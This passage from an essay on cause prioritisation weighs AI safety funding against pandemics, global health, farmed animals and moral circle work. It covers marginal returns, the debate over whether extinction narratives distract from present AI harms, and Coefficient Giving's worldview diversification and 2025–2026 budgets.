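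Longtermists can reply that other causes have the same problem. The effects of malaria nets over a million years are also unknown, so someone who cares about all those effects can't cite cluelessness as a reason to prefer nets. They can add that uncertainty comes in degrees. We may know little about the year 3000, but we can reasonably think that human extinction would make a good future less likely. Both replies are fair. The second gives some support to work that clearly reduces the chance of extinction, but much less to a project whose effect on that chance is in doubt.

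A donor who counts only people alive today can ignore effects a million years from now and still consider the deaths of eight billion people bad. The donor has to ask whether a safety project would make AI more dangerous in the next ten years, but evidence can help answer that. For example, researchers can check whether companies used an earlier safety technique to release more powerful models sooner.

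## AI risk compared with other uses of the same resources

A donor who believes that AI safety work does a lot of good still has to ask what else the money could do. Whether AI risk is the highest priority also depends partly on what "highest priority" means. It could mean that AI risk ranks first, that it deserves the largest share of a budget, or that working on it is the best next step for one person. Any of these can be true without the others.

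### Rankings, budgets and next steps

Suppose a funder has $100 million to divide between AI safety and global health, in blocks of $20 million. The best AI projects run out quickly, while health charities can do nearly the same work in one district after another. The table shows the expected number of lives each block would save.

| Block of $20 million | AI safety | Global health |
|---|---|---|
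| First | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Second | 6,000 | 3,900 |
| Third | 3,500 | 3,800 |
| Fourth | 2,000 | 3,700 |
| Fifth | 1,000 | 3,600 |

AI safety ranks first because the first $20 million does the most good there. But a third $20 million for AI safety would save only 3,500 lives, fewer than the first $20 million for health. The best plan for a $100 million budget gives $40 million to AI safety and $60 million to health, and saves 27,700 lives. Spending everything on AI safety would save 22,500. A funder with only $40 million should spend all of it on AI safety, so the best share for AI safety falls from 100% to 40% as the budget grows from $40 million to $100 million.

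Funders consider how quickly returns fall as they give more to a cause. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says in *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) that it expects returns to fall more slowly on GiveWell's recommendations than on its own health grants. Its funding for those recommendations should therefore change the most when its budget grows or shrinks.

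A person's best next step can differ again, because people and money are not interchangeable. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, hiring one fewer grantmaker usually means that millions of dollars go unspent for another year. Someone who could do that job well may achieve far more by taking it than by donating part of a salary, and an extra dollar may achieve little until someone has time to decide where it should go.

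### Pandemics and nuclear war

Advocates of work on pandemics use many of the same arguments as advocates of AI safety. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* argues that most of the risk of a global biological catastrophe comes from engineered diseases, because natural diseases don't evolve to kill as many people as possible. It adds that AI may be increasing the danger and that defence is tractable and severely neglected. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* names threats such as mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life, and viruses engineered with AI tools. Better masks and rapid vaccines would help against an engineered virus whether or not it was designed with AI, so some of this work also reduces AI risk.

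Some longtermists who put AI first argue that a pandemic or a nuclear war would almost certainly leave survivors, and that about a thousand people might be enough to rebuild the population. Others reply that civilisation might never recover, or that a badly damaged world might handle AI less carefully.

How AI risk compares with pandemic risk depends on whether future people count. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a pandemic kills five billion of the eight billion people alive, and one such pandemic in ten leads to a permanent collapse. The chance of a permanent collapse is then 0.5%, a twentieth of Ord's 10% estimate for AI. If only people alive today count, the pandemic risk equals about a 3% chance of everyone dying, measured in expected deaths. That is nearly a third of the AI risk, assuming an AI catastrophe would kill everyone.

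Suppose that AI safety gets five times as much money as work on pandemics, roughly the ratio in Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants, and that a 1% increase in spending reduces each risk by the same proportion. By a longtermist's values, the next dollar would do about four times as much good on AI as on pandemics, while for someone who counts only the present, it would do about one and a half times as much good on pandemics as on AI. Government spending on public health makes the real ratio hard to calculate, but two reasonable donors could rank these causes differently.

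Ord gave full-scale nuclear war a 5% chance over the century. If such a war came before advanced AI, it would change who built the AI and under what conditions. An expert on nuclear weapons may also do more good by staying in that field than by moving to AI risk.

### Global health and farmed animals

Global health has much better evidence than AI safety. A large randomised trial found that mass distribution of the antibiotic azithromycin cut child deaths by about 14%. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes a $6.3 million grant to deliver the drug to infants in Burkina Faso. Nobody can run a similar trial on human extinction. Either cause can have the lower estimated cost per life saved, depending on the guesses used, so a donor who distrusts guesses may choose between them on the quality of the evidence.

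Other causes also still need plenty of funding. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* describes urgent needs created by cuts in foreign aid. GiveWell expects its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025 (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026).

Work on farmed animals also has visible results. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) credits the organization's work with improving the lives of more than three billion animals, mainly by getting companies to promise better conditions in their supply chains. It projects that existing reforms, if they stay in place, will help another ten billion animals over the next decade.

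How AI risk compares with other causes depends on how much an animal's suffering matters. Suppose $5,000 can either save a child who would live another 60 years or spare 6,000 hens one year each in a cage. The hens come first if sparing one hen that year is worth more than a hundredth of a year of healthy human life. Someone who gives hens no weight would consider the second option worthless. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* says such rankings depend almost entirely on moral assumptions, not on new data. The same applies when we compare hens with AI safety, because the usual estimates of AI risk count only human lives.

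### Widening moral concern

Some altruists agree that the far future matters most but would rather widen humanity's moral circle, the set of beings whose interests people take seriously. They think AI alignment could preserve a civilisation that treats most of its minds terribly. Powerful beings might exploit weaker ones, or even threaten to torture them to extort a rival. Many of the victims might be artificial minds without faces or voices, so people would find them easy to ignore.

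80,000 Hours has defended preventing extinction by arguing that it keeps options open, since later generations can study whether civilisation should expand. Advocates of moral circle work object that this assumes later generations will do the research, reach a good answer and act on it. People who doubt that the future will be good may also doubt that assumption.

To illustrate the disagreement, let a good future be worth 100, an equally bad one −100 and an empty one 0. The table compares raising the chance of survival by one percentage point with turning one in a hundred surviving futures from bad to good, assuming that humanity will probably survive.

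| Surviving futures that are good | Average value of survival | Gain from one more point of survival | Gain from improving one future in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4 | 0.04 | about 2 |
| 75% | 50 | 0.5 | about 2 |
| 95% | 90 | 0.9 | about 2 |

Improving values is worth about fifty times as much as an equal improvement in survival for someone in the first row, and about twice as much for an optimist in the last row. But the table leaves out the resources each improvement requires. The advocates themselves regard this as the best objection to their view, because technical research may be much easier than changing a society's values. The optimist should prefer alignment if improving survival takes less than half the resources of an equal improvement in values.

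Advocates also argue that moral circle work is highly neglected, and that progress is possible because humanity has gradually extended its concern to more beings. They admit that most of their judgments about the far future are intuitions. Their case is strongest for people who already doubt that the future will be good on balance. Like Vinding's argument for indirect levers, their case can also favour work that affects AI, such as persuading developers to care about animals.

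### Whether any cause is neutral about AI

A broader argument is that everyone should work on something related to AI because it will soon transform whatever people care about. Such a transformation is plausible, but if AI changes the value of someone's work, they may have reason to do the same work sooner, do it differently or drop it.

Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, if people manage it safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for health aid. It treats this as a secondary reason to spend its health money faster now. *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (Mousa, 2026) invited proposals for health and economic projects that take such changes into account. Under both decisions, the health work remains separate from AI safety work.

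A rough calculation suggests that thinking about AI favours quick health projects over slow ones, but does little to weaken the case for malaria nets. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone in ten years. A child whom a net saves today can then expect 55 more years instead of 60, so the net loses only about 8% of its value. A programme that will start saving lives in 20 years loses 55% of its value if there is also a 50% chance that AI-driven growth will have ended the need for it.

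Animal advocates have debated this question in more detail. Some argue that if human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving in five to ten years, ending factory farming by 2100 is the wrong goal. They would instead aim for advanced AI, and the people who control it, to respect animals' interests by 2030, while keeping some projects that would help animals if AI takes longer. AI might make meat substitutes so cheap that factory farms close. But if the farming lobby influenced it, AI might find ways to pack animals closer together, or to replace cows with fish, which use feed more efficiently.

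One proposal is to add text sympathetic to animals to models' training data. One objection is that human feedback shapes the values a model expresses more than this text does, so persuading the people who set the feedback rules might work better. The person who raised this objection didn't know whether it would hold for more powerful systems, or whether feedback changes a model's real values. Using AI to interpret animal sounds is also disputed, because it might help people understand whales but could also help hunters find them.

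Most of these proposals are for animal advocacy that takes AI into account. The list also includes general AI safety, because advocates expect that a catastrophe for humans would probably be one for animals too. That isn't obvious for farmed animals, since human extinction would end factory farming.

Nearly every cause depends on avoiding nuclear war, but that doesn't mean every charity should campaign for disarmament. Similarly, the argument that other causes depend on AI going well gives almost everyone a reason to plan with AI in mind. It supports switching to work on AI risk only for people who could help their cause more by doing so than by working on that cause's best projects.

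### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of the focus on extinction often say that it distracts from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this argument from articles and interviews. It has two premises:

1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI.
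2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would cause a distraction. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated debates about their industries, usually by playing down risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. The second premise also assumes that attention is fixed, but concern about one danger of AI may draw attention to others.

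Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms, though they accept that some distraction is possible. They are probably right about the stronger versions of the argument. But their examples show only that politicians still deal with present harms, not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so the paper is not a neutral assessment.

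*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports a more direct test, using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The headlines about the threat to humanity made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who saw these headlines rated the impact of present harms about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, but a larger follow-up did not find this effect.

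*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this doesn't settle what happens inside institutions, where the evidence is mixed. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) finds a "visibility gap" between well-documented harms and the mainly hypothetical issues that some of the most influential international initiatives focus on. Three of the four sessions on risks at Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit covered subjects related to extinction. In American states, by contrast, 44% of the reports by state AI committees discussed misinformation and none discussed AI pursuing its own goals, according to *Regulating AI* (2026).

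Funding for work on AI's present harms did not collapse when extinction from AI became a popular subject in the spring of 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. These grants might have been larger if extinction had received less attention, but they don't suggest a severe loss of funding.

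Advocates of AI safety may have a practical reason to talk about present harms. After testing messages on 1,063 people, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that public concern rises when campaigns discuss jobs, relationships and mental health. They think campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) raises a deeper objection, to the method of setting priorities. It sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how automated systems affect people. The paper takes long-term risks seriously but objects to treating the arrival of AGI as inevitable, presenting guesses about it as precise probabilities, and treating a calculation as morally neutral when it can't represent dignity or rights. It argues that once a calculation includes almost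 endless future generations, any harm that affects only the present will be outweighed.

This objection is good against the largest longtermist estimates but much weaker against a case that counts only people alive today. Preparing for a substantial chance of AGI also doesn't require believing that it is inevitable. The point about rights is stronger for governments than for donors. A court doesn't ask whether hearing a discrimination case is the best use of public money, because the victim has a right to a remedy even if spending the money on AI safety would save more lives.

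Loi and colleagues also describe how present harms could lead to a global disaster. In their account, rights violations weaken democracy, weaker democracies cooperate less well, and a world that can't cooperate can't deal with existential threats. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues similarly that today's systems could make other existential risks worse. If so, some work on present harms also reduces existential risk, though its advocates would still have to estimate by how much.

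People working on different problems can compete for money even when they don't compete for attention. A grant for AI safety can't also pay for an audit of a welfare agency's software, but without the grant, the money might have gone to malaria nets rather than the audit. To find out what a grant displaces, we have to look at how the funder divides its budget.

### Dividing money among worldviews

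Coefficient Giving divides its money among four outlooks on what matters and how to achieve it, a practice called worldview diversification. One outlook focuses on measurable gains in health and wellbeing, often for the world's poorest people. The others focus on preventing global catastrophes, supporting scientific and technological progress, and extending moral concern to animals.

Coefficient Giving acknowledges a serious argument against dividing money among worldviews. An investor diversifies to avoid ruin, but a philanthropist can't go bankrupt in the same sense and should be willing to take larger risks for a larger expected benefit. On this argument, if one worldview offers much better opportunities, money spent on the others is wasted.

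Coefficient Giving's main reply is that there may be no common scale for comparing the worldviews, so it divides money roughly by how credible it finds each one. Suppose a funder gives 60% credence to a view that counts only present people and 40% to longtermism, and that a dollar can do a million times as much good on the longtermist view. Maximising expected value across the two would give longtermism the whole budget, even if the funder's credence in it fell to 1%. Dividing the budget by credence would give it 40%. This prevents one view from taking the whole budget because of the large numbers it involves, which is what Loi and colleagues fear, but Coefficient Giving accepts that it will not maximise impact by any single standard.

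Diminishing returns are a second argument for diversification, and this argument holds even if causes can be compared on a common scale. Diversification also lets staff learn from several fields and change direction when new evidence appears. How much each cause receives still depends on how the funder draws the boundaries between worldviews. For example, an AI catastrophe would kill people alive today, so AI safety might also deserve some of the money set aside for helping present people, though that money is meant for work with evidence and measurable results.

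Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, about a third of it to AI safety. The table combines the organization's 2025 and 2026 figures from *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and its other announcements.

| Area | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and field-building | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $65 million | over $150 million by September |
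| Health and wellbeing of people and farmed animals | over $400 million | at least $1 billion, for GiveWell's recommendations alone |

Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, but it still gives about as much to global health as to AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation, is smaller than the $276 million that it and GiveWell together provided for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

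However, Coefficient Giving calls the health figure a one-off surge, which it made mainly because it expects other donors to give much more in the coming years. *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) explains that organisations need time to grow before they can use that money well, and acknowledges that the money may never come. The split shows how one funder handled its uncertainty in one year, rather than how much each cause deserves.

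More spending has also lowered the standard that health grants must meet. Coefficient Giving used to fund projects that saved a year of healthy life for about $50, and will now pay about $100. The remaining health projects do less good per dollar, which makes AI safety somewhat more competitive for additional funding. *Eric Dalva's Quick takes* calls the increase in funding for GiveWell a bad decision, arguing that AI, biosecurity and several other causes offer much higher returns over ten years.

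Comparisons of returns are uncertain even within global health. When researchers at GiveWell and Coefficient Giving assessed the same sample of Coefficient Giving's policy and research grants in 2025, their estimates differed about threefold. Evaluators of such grants have to guess how often projects succeed and how long the effects last, and comparisons with AI safety need even harder guesses. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, sees GiveWell's safer grants as a modest form of worldview diversification, while his co-author on the announcement thinks the comparison of returns already accounts for their advantages.

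Small donors don't need to copy this split. Coefficient Giving thinks it can make sense for them to concentrate on one area, but their gifts may affect what large funders do. When GiveWell raises less from other people, its best unfunded projects are more likely to meet Coefficient Giving's standard for funding. A donor who gives $5,000 for malaria nets may therefore free some of Coefficient Giving's money for other work, so the effect of the gift depends partly on how that money is spent.
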